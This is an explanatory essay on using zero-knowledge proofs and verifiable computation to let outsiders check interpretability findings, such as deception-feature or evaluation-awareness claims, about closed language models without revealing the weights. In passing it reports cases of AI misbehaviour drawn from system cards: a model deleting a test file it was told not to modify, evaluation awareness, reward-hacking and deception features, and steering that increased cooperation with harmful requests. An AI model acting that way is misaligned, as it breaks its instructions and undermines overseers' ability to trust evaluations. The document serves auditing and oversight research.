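# Zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable computation in place of trusted auditors of AI interpretability claims

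## What does an interpretability auditor check, and what is taken on trust?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model while it runs, rather than its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field's most ambitious strand, describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a neural network's capabilities, and lists the methods themselves among the unsolved problems. Developers of closed models, which the public can use but not download, now publish interpretability findings. Anthropic includes them in the system cards for its Claude models, long documents on testing and risk that accompany its releases.

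A reader outside the company cannot repeat the measurements, because the company keeps the model secret. Other industries handle this sort of problem with an auditor, an independent person whom the company lets in and whose word the public accepts. Another candidate is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Whether such a proof could replace the auditor depends on what the auditor would check, and so on what an interpretability finding consists of.

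### From weights to features

A large language model is a long calculation whose constants, called *weights*, are learned in training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect weights from theft, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode "the core intelligence of an AI".

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, changes it, and passes it to the next layer. The list at a given layer and token is called the *activation*. It is written h(x) for a text x and has d entries, typically thousands in a large model. Activations change with the text, although the weights stay the same. Most interpretability research studies what the activations encode.

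The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes an activation h(x) and returns a score for some property. A linear probe computes w·h(x) + b, where w is a list of d numbers and b is a constant, and a high score counts as "property present". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a linear probe for what it calls evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that the model represents its situation as a test. The researchers generated pairs of prompts that described the same situation, one with an explicit cue such as "this is a test" and one without. They averaged the activations separately for the prompts with and without the cue, and used the difference between the two averages as w.

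A probe tests for a property chosen in advance, whereas researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network, to rewrite activations in a larger vocabulary and look for meanings afterwards. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes an encoder that turns the d numbers of h(x) into m numbers, with m much larger than d. A rule called TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, which gives the sparse code c(x). A decoder then turns c(x) back into d numbers, and training pushes the result close to the original activation. Only a few dictionary entries are active at a time, for example 50 of 65,000, and researchers hope that each entry comes to stand for something specific.

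Each entry is a *feature*. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts on which its value is highest and writing down what those texts have in common. For Mythos Preview, the labels included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card. These labels come from a person or another model, not from the mathematics.

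Probes and features show correlations. To find out what a direction in the activations causes, researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing the activations during a run and observing the output. Anthropic subtracted a small multiple of three directions related to evaluation awareness while running an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then mentioned being tested less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful. Subtracting control directions, built from innocuous sentence pairs about trains, had smaller or insignificant effects. A *circuit* maps which features in earlier layers feed which features in later ones. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic tried out in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, are an attempt to draw such maps.

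The running example will be the claim that *feature j at layer L fires on deceptive prompts and rarely on honest ones.* Testing it requires a set D of deceptive prompts, a set H of honest ones, and a threshold τ. The feature fires on a prompt if the highest value of c_j at any token exceeds τ. The claim then reduces to two fractions, the share of D and the share of H on which the feature fires. A developer might report 92% and 3% (invented figures). Both fractions depend on the choice of τ and the choice to use the highest value across tokens.

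Developers already rely on similar findings. According to *Section 4b*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic picked out features for deception, reward hacking and distress, and an automated pipeline used them when sampling transcripts from the model's later training.

For an open model, anyone with enough computing power can test such a claim without the developer's permission. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception detection using raw activations with detection using sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with public weights. The features, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, gave no clear improvement and scored about the same or slightly lower on most datasets. This result weakens the running claim, or at least the idea that a deception feature adds much to a plain probe.

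### Why the weights stay secret

The most obvious reason is theft. The RAND study, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and covered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to Irregular's page *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Sharing a model's weights also creates a risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which the company says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Anyone holding the weights could run the model without the classifiers that surround it, and could also train away its refusals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which further training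 on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep weights secret, because the weights are the product and a competitor who had them would not need to train a model. They guard even their models' outputs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's defences against illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's answers.

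Publishing the activations while withholding the weights would not be safe. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as products of weights and activations, may let a recipient reconstruct the weights.

### Why outputs cannot settle it

Outsiders can send a model prompts and look at the answers, which Casper and colleagues call *black-box* access. *White-box* access covers weights, activations, gradients (how the output would shift if a weight or an activation changed) and the freedom to train the model further. Between the two they place "de facto" white-box access, where auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. In their table of methods, mechanistic interpretability is possible only with white-box or de facto white-box access.

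Suppose we add a unit to layer L of any network that responds strongly to deceptive prompts, and set every connection from that unit to later layers to zero. The new network gives the same output as the old one on every possible input, but its activations at layer L differ. The running claim can therefore be true of one network and false of the other, and no number of queries would show the difference.

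Casper and colleagues make two further points that matter even where the question is about behaviour. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but without extra assumptions it cannot guarantee that one does not. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them while the underlying fault remains. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's views. An auditor with only black-box access can collect conversations and look for pandering. With the activations, the auditor could ask whether any classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If none could, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently, which is stronger evidence than any pile of transcripts. (In practice an auditor would only learn that the classifiers they tried had failed, and Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are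 imperfect.)

Outputs cannot confirm or refute a finding about a model's internals that a developer offers as evidence of safety, but testing them is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it has the advantages of working on any kind of model and showing the auditor how the system behaves in use. A regulator who cares only about harm may reasonably prefer to test for harm, since a feature can fire without changing anything the model writes, as the added unit in the construction does.

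### Six things a reader has to believe

Suppose, then, that a developer publishes the running claim with its two percentages. To accept it, a reader has to believe the following.

1. The developer measured the right model. The weights behind the percentages are the ones customers use, and the sparse autoencoder is the one the developer describes.
2. The developer ran the measurement as described, with the stated layer, threshold and rule for choosing active features, and reported the numbers that came out.
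3. The developer chose the inputs fairly. The deceptive and honest prompts resemble what the model meets in use, and nobody picked them because they gave a good result.
4. The measured quantity means what its label says. Feature j tracks deception, and not some word or format that happens to go with it in the test prompts.
5. The developer left out nothing important, such as a second deception feature that behaves differently or a failed test.
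6. Someone answers for the conclusion, and will bear a cost if it turns out to be wrong.

An error in any one of these can invalidate the claim even if the other five hold. Later sections use the same numbers.

### What two system cards let a reader check

Anthropic's system cards are a favorable test case because Anthropic is frank in them about the limits of its methods. The Mythos Preview card from April 2026 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, are enough for this purpose.

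On whether the right model was tested (item 1), a reader gets assurances and some warnings. The company explains in the September card that it takes snapshots of a model during training, runs its evaluations on the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and gives outside evaluators different iterations to test. The steering results for Mythos Preview came from a version earlier than the final one, on slightly different scenarios, and Anthropic cautions that the numbers may not match others in the card. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, for the next release, the independent evaluation group METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Readers could not have noticed these mismatches without disclosure, because nothing public ties a published number to a particular set of weights.

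Anthropic describes the method (item 2) well. For the steering experiment, it gives the source of the vectors, the scaling rule and the strength (0.1 times the normalised magnitude). It says it stopped there because stronger steering began to produce degenerate text. A researcher with the weights could come close to repeating the experiment, but without them could check only the arithmetic. For example, in a control test on 465 transcripts from internal use, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. It gives the rate as roughly 0.3%, which is correct (7/2,700 is 0.26%).

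A reader can also do little to check the choice of inputs (item 3). Those 465 transcripts came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company warns that the rate of spurious evaluation awareness could be higher in higher-stakes settings. An outsider has to take the selection of transcripts on trust. The prompts used to build the probe explicitly said "this is a test", and few of the company's actual users would have typed anything like them.

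The problem with the label (item 4) is better documented, because researchers have studied it on models whose internals they could access. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took features that seemed to mark reasoning because they fired more on reasoning text than on other text, and inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made between 45% and 90% of the candidate features fire. Many of them seem to have been tracking vocabulary. A deception feature chosen the same way, by comparing deceptive prompts with honest ones, could be tracking phrases like "don't tell anyone", and no outsider can run the word-insertion test on a closed model.

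Anthropic found the evaluation-awareness probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with its other instrument, an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into short written descriptions. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file although Anthropic had told it not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader over about a tenth of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for self-aware rule breaking and none for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may well be right, but the verbalizer might also tend to mention grading whenever a prompt mentions rewards, as this one did. The card doesn't give enough evidence to decide between these explanations, and a reader cannot gather more.

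Omissions (item 5) are the hardest to check from outside. A reader can see the gaps that Anthropic points out, for instance that it did not test whether unspoken thoughts of a grader affected what the model wrote. Anthropic also deliberately redacted parts of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which supports its overall judgement of danger. The report has a section on the scope of the redactions, but a reader still cannot tell whether the missing material matters.

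Item 6 is the only one a reader can partly settle from the documents alone. Anthropic publishes the cards under its own name, and in the September card it lists the legal regimes it considers itself subject to, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also reports in that card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Help Net Security lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2, but testing how a model behaves does not make an outside group answerable for a statement about the model's features. The September card and the August risk report both contain Claude's review of the company's assessment, but nobody can hold Claude to account.

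## How can a developer prove a calculation without showing the weights?

Items 1 and 2 on the list of things a reader has to believe are that the developer used the right weights and did the stated arithmetic on them. Both are claims about a calculation with secret numbers, and cryptographers have known since the 1980s that someone can prove such a claim without revealing the numbers. Lecture notes from MIT credit the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who saw that a classical proof, a list of steps anyone can read, could not do this. They replaced it with a conversation in which the person checking asks unpredictable questions and accepts a tiny risk of error.

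Most systems that researchers have since built for AI prove that a particular model gave a particular output on a particular input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable inference. A finding about activations starts from the same calculation, since the activations are its intermediate results.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

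The developer is the *prover*, and anyone may be the *verifier*. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives a simple example. Alice picks a random password x and publishes z = h(x), where h is a hash function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Later she wants to show Bob that she published z. Sending him x would prove it, but would also let him impersonate her. With a zero-knowledge proof, she can convince him that she knows an x with h(x) = z without revealing anything else about x.

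The public claim is the *statement*, and the secret that makes it true is the *witness*. For a language model, the statement contains the input, the output and a fingerprint of the weights. The witness is the weights and every intermediate number the model calculates.

A proof system needs three properties. *Completeness* means a prover with a true statement and a valid witness convinces an honest verifier. *Soundness* means no prover can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

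*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains the usual definition of "learns nothing" through a *simulator*, a program that never sees the witness but produces conversations that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. If a simulator exists, the verifier can work out nothing from a real conversation that they couldn't have worked out alone by running the simulator.

Most systems in this field are zkSNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means it is a single message. An "argument" is slightly weaker than a proof in the strict sense, because convincing proofs of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. "Of knowledge" means the prover must have the witness.

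### Fixing the weights in advance

The developer must first fix which weights the proof will cover. It does so with a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the data. A commitment is *binding* if nobody can later produce different data with the same fingerprint, and *hiding* if the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data.

The usual example of a commitment to the weights is a Merkle tree. The developer cuts the weights into four blocks and hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, and those two together to get the root, which is typically 32 bytes long. The developer publishes the root. To open the third block later, it reveals that block along with h₄ and h₁₂, and the verifier recomputes the root from them and checks that it matches the published one. With a billion blocks, the verifier needs about 30 hashes to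 check one block. Swapping a block without changing the root would require two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find for a good hash function.

A plain Merkle tree commits a developer to its weights but does not necessarily hide them. If a block holds only four 8-bit weights, it has about four billion possible contents, and anyone who sees its hash can try them all. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving responses from commercial models, therefore mixes a random value, called a salt, into each block before hashing it.

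### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Running a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, in which the model multiplies tables of activations by tables of weights. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 that checking a product is much cheaper than calculating it. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and the claimed product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. B times r is (17, 23), and A times that is (63, 143). C times r is also (63, 143), so the check passes. If the prover had written 20 in place of 19, C times r would be (64, 143) and the check would fail.

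The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices by the textbook method takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million.

A prover who knows r beforehand can get a wrong answer past the check. The row (21, 21) is wrong, but 21 × 1 + 21 × 2 is also 63, so a prover who expected r = (1, 2) could have used it in place of (19, 22). With r = (1, 3), the true row gives 85 and the false one 84. Thaler sets r to (1, s, s², ...) for a single random number s, so multiplying a row by r gives a polynomial in s. Two different polynomials of degree n − 1 agree on at most n − 1 values, so very few choices of s would let a wrong row pass.

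The chance of missing an error depends on how many values r can take. Proof systems calculate in a *finite field*, for example the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 17, the number 22 becomes 5. For n × n matrices, the chance of missing an error is at most (n − 1)/p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which proves the outputs of whole-number versions of the open Qwen models, uses a p of about 2.1 billion. With 5,120 columns, the chance would be about one in 416,000, which is too high when a dishonest prover can try again. *Sable* therefore draws the random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the chance to below one in 10³³.

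### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, but in a closed model the weights and activations are secret. The *sumcheck protocol* avoids this problem by reducing a claim about a large sum until the verifier needs only one value from each matrix. The prover can then supply these values with a proof that they are correct.

Suppose A holds activations and B holds weights, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, and let A(x, k) be the entry in row x and column k. The formula (1 − x) × row 0 + x × row 1 extends A(x, k) to other values of x and returns the original rows at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 3 it gives −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8). The same formula applied to the columns of B at y = 2 gives −1 × (5, 7) + 2 × (6, 8) = (7, 9). Applied to both the rows and the columns of C, it gives C(3, 2) = 121.

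If C really is the product, then 121 must equal 7 × 7 + 8 × 9, and it does. A wrong C would almost always give some other number at a random point (x, y), for the same reason as before. What remains is a claim about a sum over k:

A(3, 0) × B(0, 2) + A(3, 1) × B(1, 2) = 121.

The prover now replaces k by a variable X and sends the resulting polynomial. The activations follow the line 7 + X and the weights the line 7 + 2X, so the polynomial is

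g(X) = (7 + X)(7 + 2X) = 49 + 21X + 2X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, then draws a random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 204. The claim about the sum now reduces to A(3, 5) × B(5, 2) = 204. The prover supplies the two values, 12 and 17, and the verifier checks that their product is 204.

Suppose the prover had written 20 for 19. The claimed total would be 123, and the prover would need a matching polynomial, such as 50 + 21X + 2X², which passes the first test because 50 + 73 = 123. At X = 5 it gives 205, but the true values still multiply to 204. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to draw one of them.

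a16z crypto's *The Sumcheck Protocol* describes reducing a sum of 2ᵛ values to a single value in v rounds, so a matrix with 5,120 columns, padded to 8,192, takes 13 rounds. The random value the verifier draws in each round determines the total that the next round must match. In Thaler's example, the eight values of a three-variable polynomial add up to 12, and the prover first sends 8X³ + 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11. The verifier draws 2, where this polynomial equals 69, so the values of the prover's next polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up to 69. The prover sends 34 + X, whose values are 34 and 35. The chance that the verifier accepts a wrong total is at most v × d divided by the size of the field, where d is the polynomial's highest degree in any one variable.

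### Opening one value of the committed weights

In the small example, the verifier still has to take the prover's word that B(5, 2) is 17. A *polynomial commitment* lets the prover show that an extended value such as B(5, 2) follows from the committed weights without sending them.

Repeated folding is one way to get the value. Combining the two entries in each row of B with the challenge y = 2 turns the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) into 7 and 9. Combining those with the challenge 5 gives −4 × 7 + 5 × 9 = 17. Each fold halves the list. Solberg's prover first doubles the length of the list of weights with an error-correcting code, in which changing one weight changes more than half of the coded list. It commits to the coded list with a Merkle tree, then folds the list, commits to each shorter version, and opens randomly chosen positions so that the verifier can check that the folds are consistent.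 A prover who cheats on the folding must corrupt a large share of the positions, and the random openings are very likely to hit one.

The other value, A(3, 5) = 12, comes from the activations. An earlier step of the model produced them, so the prover treats this value as a claim about that step's output and proves it with another sumcheck.

The steps so far do not hide the weights. As ZKProof (2020) notes, sumcheck by itself is neither zero-knowledge nor succinct for claims with a secret witness, but combining it with cryptographic commitments can provide both properties. Without further protection, the value 17 reveals information about the weights. It equals 4 × 5 − 8 × 6 − 5 × 7 + 10 × 8, which gives the verifier a linear equation in the four secret weights. A few more proofs with other random numbers would give the verifier enough equations to solve for all four. At full scale, Solberg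 estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight, because each proof opens 153 new positions in every column of coded weights. Solberg concludes that the system as built suits only models whose weights are already public.

The usual remedy is masking. The prover commits to a random polynomial m and states its total. The verifier then picks ρ, and the prover runs the sumcheck on g + ρm. The messages look random, but the verifier still catches a false total. The weight openings need similar random padding.

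### Lookups for softmax and activation functions

Sumcheck suits multiplication and addition. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also uses functions that are awkward to express with those operations. Softmax raises e to each attention score in a row, then divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive shares that add up to one. Activation functions such as GELU and SiLU apply a nonlinear function to each number separately.

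Proof systems use tables for nonlinear functions such as softmax and GELU. The designers list every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the list. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries for softmax, GELU, SiLU and normalisation, with an average relative error of 0.026% for GELU.

For softmax, Solberg subtracts each score from the highest in its row, then uses a table to look up the exponential of the negated difference as a whole number between 0 and 1,024. If we ignore the scaling factors, scores of 5 and 3 give differences of 0 and 2, and the table returns 1,024 and 139. Dividing each by their total, 1,163, gives shares of 88.0% and 12.0%, close to the exact values of 88.1% and 11.9%. The division uses a second table, which contains reciprocals.

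Proving that many values all come from a table takes a trick named LogUp. Say the table contains 3, 5 and 7, and the calculation used 3, 3 and 7. The prover states how often it used each entry (2, 0 and 1), and the verifier checks at a random point Z that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7) = 2/(Z − 3) + 0/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 7).

If the prover had used 8, no choice of counts would balance the equation, except at a few points. To check an input-output pair, the prover first combines the two into one number using another random multiplier.

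Finite fields allow a dishonest prover to cheat by repetition. If the prover used the forbidden 8 exactly p times, the terms for 8 would add up to p/(Z − 8), which is zero modulo p, and the check would pass. A 16,384-token text run through Solberg's largest model involves about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, which is 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, about a billion, so that no value can occur p times in a chunk.

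Lookups also handle rounding. To prove that 1,000 divided by 64 rounds down to 15, the prover supplies a remainder of 40. The verifier's checks confirm that 15 × 64 + 40 = 1,000 and that 40 appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 63.

### Removing the conversation

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends random numbers in each round. A developer who publishes a finding wants a single file that anyone can check later. The *Fiat–Shamir transformation* produces one by replacing each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point.

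The prover must commit to the row before learning r. The false row (21, 21) passed the check because the prover already knew r when writing the row. With Fiat–Shamir, r comes from a hash of the commitments, so changing the row changes both the commitment and r. The hash must also include every part of the statement, or the prover could adjust the missing part after learning r.

A prover working alone can still keep making changes until the hash gives a convenient number. In a live conversation, the verifier would notice the failed attempts. Designers allow for this by multiplying the chance of error by the number of hashes a cheater could try. Solberg puts the error of the interactive version at 2⁻¹⁰³, so an attacker with 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with probability at most about 2⁻⁴³. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ over the lifetime of the service.

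### One transformer layer, step by step

A proof of a layer combines all of these pieces. Solberg's version for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers per token, works roughly as follows.

| Step in the layer | Calculation | How the prover proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding and normalising | Scale each token's activation and round it to 8 bits | Lookups for rounding and for an inverse square root |
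| Queries, keys and values | Multiply by a weight matrix | Sumcheck, ending in one value of the committed weights |
| Attention scores | Multiply queries by keys | Sumcheck on activations only |
| Softmax | Turn the scores into shares | Lookups for the exponential and the reciprocal |
| Mixing | Multiply the shares by the values | Sumcheck on activations only |
| Attention output | Multiply by a weight matrix and add to the running activation | Sumcheck, ending in one value of the weights, and lookups for rounding |
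| Feed-forward part | Multiply by two weight matrices, apply SiLU to one result, combine them, and multiply by a third | Three sumchecks with weights and a lookup for SiLU |

The proof works backward through the model. It starts with a claim about the output, and at each step of the computation it replaces a claim about the step's result with claims about the step's inputs, until the only claims left are about the public text and the committed weights. The prover has to go through the model twice, once to commit and once to prove, but it needs to hold only one layer's intermediate numbers at a time.

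Wang instead proves each layer separately, and the prover commits to the activations that pass from one layer to the next. The verifier checks that the fingerprint of the activations at the end of each layer matches the one at the start of the next. Different machines can then prove different layers at the same time. The errors from the separate proofs add up to about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model of 32 layers.

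### What an accepted proof establishes

Let W be the model's weights, x the input, y the output, and F the function that the designers wrote down for the model. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, an accepted proof shows, with a small chance of error, that the prover knows weights W that match the published commitment and that running F with W on x gives y.

Proving that a developer knows a weight file matching a Merkle root is stronger than proving that such a file exists. The root is so short that an enormous number of files must share it, so the existence of a match would mean little. Cryptographers therefore ask for *knowledge soundness*, which means, roughly, that anyone able to produce accepted proofs could also produce the weights W.

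F has to include even rules that seem obvious. In Solberg's system, it specifies when the model stops writing. Without that rule, every beginning of a valid answer would also be valid, so a server could cut an answer short and still prove it. Solberg's soundness theorem also assumes that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but the developer of a closed one would have to prove it separately.

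The field can also let a prover pass off one number as another. With p = 17, for example, 22 and 5 are equal. Solberg bounds every intermediate number so that any equation that holds modulo p also holds for ordinary whole numbers. For the same reason, F contains no floating-point arithmetic, the rounded decimal arithmetic that AI chips normally use. The proof covers an integer surrogate of the model, and it doesn't establish that customers use that surrogate or that the commitment belongs to the product they pay for. Solberg's verifier has to get the commitment from a public registry, never from the server it is checking.

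The proof also does not establish when or where the calculation took place. Song acknowledges this, describing the claim as one about having a valid record of the calculation, not about which chip did what.

Some systems deliberately prove a weaker statement. Song checks the model's ordinary floating-point run, within a tolerance, and only on randomly chosen parts. By default, a provider could skip almost half of the computing work, or substitute almost half of the generated tokens, and still have its proof accepted. Song argues that the check is useful anyway because realistic shortcuts, such as switching to a cheaper model, corrupt far more than half. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. A reader told only that "the proof verified" would not know which statement had been proved.

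### Why proving is slow

Checking a proof is fast compared with making one, which took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself in Solberg's measurements. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons why proving is slow, starting with the arithmetic. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use field elements of 31 to 64 bits in newer systems and about 256 bits in those that use elliptic curves. Each 256-bit multiplication requires many smaller ones, and until recently the parts of the chip that make AI fast went unused during proving. Smaller fields are faster, but they need the limits on intermediate numbers described above.

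Another cause is the size of the witness. A chip running a model can discard most intermediate numbers after using them, but a prover has to account for all of them. Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion field elements for one text of 16,384 tokens, almost twenty times the number of weights in the model. Attention accounts for much of this. In each of the 40 heads in each of the 64 layers, every token has a score for itself and each token before it. That makes about 340 billion scores, and each one needs a softmax lookup.

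The prover then has to encode and hash everything it commits to. Xia and colleagues cite a case where committing to and proving one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, about 1.1 gigabytes of data, took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, argues that committing to data and proving that it is well formed dominate the prover's work, and that the fastest designs use sumcheck to commit to as little as possible. The prover's work generally grows with the length of the input, but in the fine-tuning systems that Xia and colleagues measured, opening the weights took nearly the same time for inputs of 64 tokens and of 2,048, since the weights do not change with the text.

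Finally, the prover is limited by memory. Proving one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. When even one layer is too large, the prover has to move data between the chip and the host computer, or recalculate it when needed.

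## How would a developer prove one finding from a probe or a sparse autoencoder?

Nobody seems to have published a system that proves a probe or sparse-autoencoder result on a language model's activations. The parts for one exist, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining them. In its protocol, an auditor picks a metric, such as the model's error in predicting the next token of a text. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them.

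One of their scores is the gap between the model's error on two groups of texts. The running claim also compares two groups, but by how often feature j fires. Liang and colleagues point out that a new score changes only the last piece of the proof, so replacing the error with this count is in principle a small change. They timed each kind of operation separately on synthetic numbers and added up the times, but they have not tested the whole design on a real model. The construction below is one step further from practice, since it combines known parts that nobody has yet run together.

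### The statement and the witness

In this example, a developer has a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, with 64 layers, 5,120 numbers per token at each layer and about 32 billion weights. The developer has trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) features on the activations at layer 43. The test set has 1,000 deceptive prompts and 1,000 honest ones, each exactly 1,024 tokens long. Feature j should fire on at least 920 of the deceptive prompts and at most 30 of the honest ones. All of these figures are invented, like the percentages they come from.

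The public statement contains

- a commitment to the model's weights, and another to the sparse autoencoder's dictionary;
- the exact whole-number calculation for layers 1 to 43 and for the encoder, including every rounding rule;
- the layer (43), the feature index j and the threshold τ;
- the rule that a feature fires on a prompt if its highest value at any token exceeds τ;
- the prompts, or a hash of them, with a label for each group;
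- the two bounds, 920 and 30.

The witness contains the weights, the dictionary, every activation up to layer 43, feature j's value at each of the 2,048,000 tokens, and a yes or no for each prompt.

If the developer moved j from the statement to the witness, an accepted proof would show only that *some* feature separates the two groups this well, which is much easier to achieve with a million features to choose from. Hiding τ would weaken the claim in the same way, but by less.

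Publishing the prompts makes the proof simpler, because the verifier can check the start of the calculation against the real text. If the prompts have to stay secret, the developer must also prove that they match the published hash. Hash functions are awkward to prove, so Wang keeps the SHA-256 hash out of the proofs. Wang says this avoids about 25,000 constraints, the equations that a proof system checks.

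The statement also reveals part of the model's design. Competitors can infer from a claim about layer 43 that the model has at least 43 layers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of such an audit: a user names any function of the hidden weights and data, and the developer publishes its output with a proof. The protocol hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which the paper lists as a limitation. Song also treats the number and width of the layers as secrets.

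### Running the model as far as layer 43

The proof works backward as before, but it starts at layer 43 instead of the output, because nothing in layers 44 to 64 can affect the activations there. This removes a third of the layers from the proof, along with the final step that turns activations into a choice of next token.

The largest job that Solberg reports has 16,384 tokens, or 16 of these prompts, so 2,000 prompts would take 125 proofs of that size.

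The proof must also show that the encoder reads the same activations that the model produced. Otherwise, the developer could feed the encoder other numbers and prove a false finding. Wang's layer proofs, which are linked by commitments to the activations, offer one way to do this, since the encoder could attach at layer 43 as if it were one more layer. The developer could then prove claims about other features at layer 43, on the same prompts, without proving the forward pass again.

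Two designs that need less computation also have the prover commit to activations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test where the prover commits to the weights and every activation. The verifier then follows a random path from an output back to the input, checking each activation on the path against the ones that feed it. Such a path could start from a feature. In Song's spot-check, the provider commits to the activations that pass between blocks of the model. Neither design suits the running claim. Even with its limit tightened to 0.1, the spot-check tolerates errors in almost a tenth of the calculation, whereas the claim about honest prompts depends on 3% of those prompts.

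### One row of the encoder

Most sparse autoencoders calculate a raw value for feature j as e·h + b, where h is the activation, e is row j of the encoder and b is a constant. A ReLU autoencoder then sets negative values to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes any value below a threshold learned for that feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probing, used JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-9B and top-k autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so a useful proof system would have to handle both kinds.

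With a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, feature j's value does not depend on any other feature, so the proof needs only one row of the encoder, which takes 5,120 multiplications per token.

Suppose the matrix A from the sumcheck example holds the activations for a two-token prompt, with (1, 2) at the first token and (3, 4) at the second. Let e = (2, 1) and b = −5. Before adding b, the values are 4 and 10. The verifier draws the random row x = 3, where the values extend to −2 × 4 + 3 × 10 = 22 and the activations extend to (7, 8). Since 7 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 22, the claim holds at that point.

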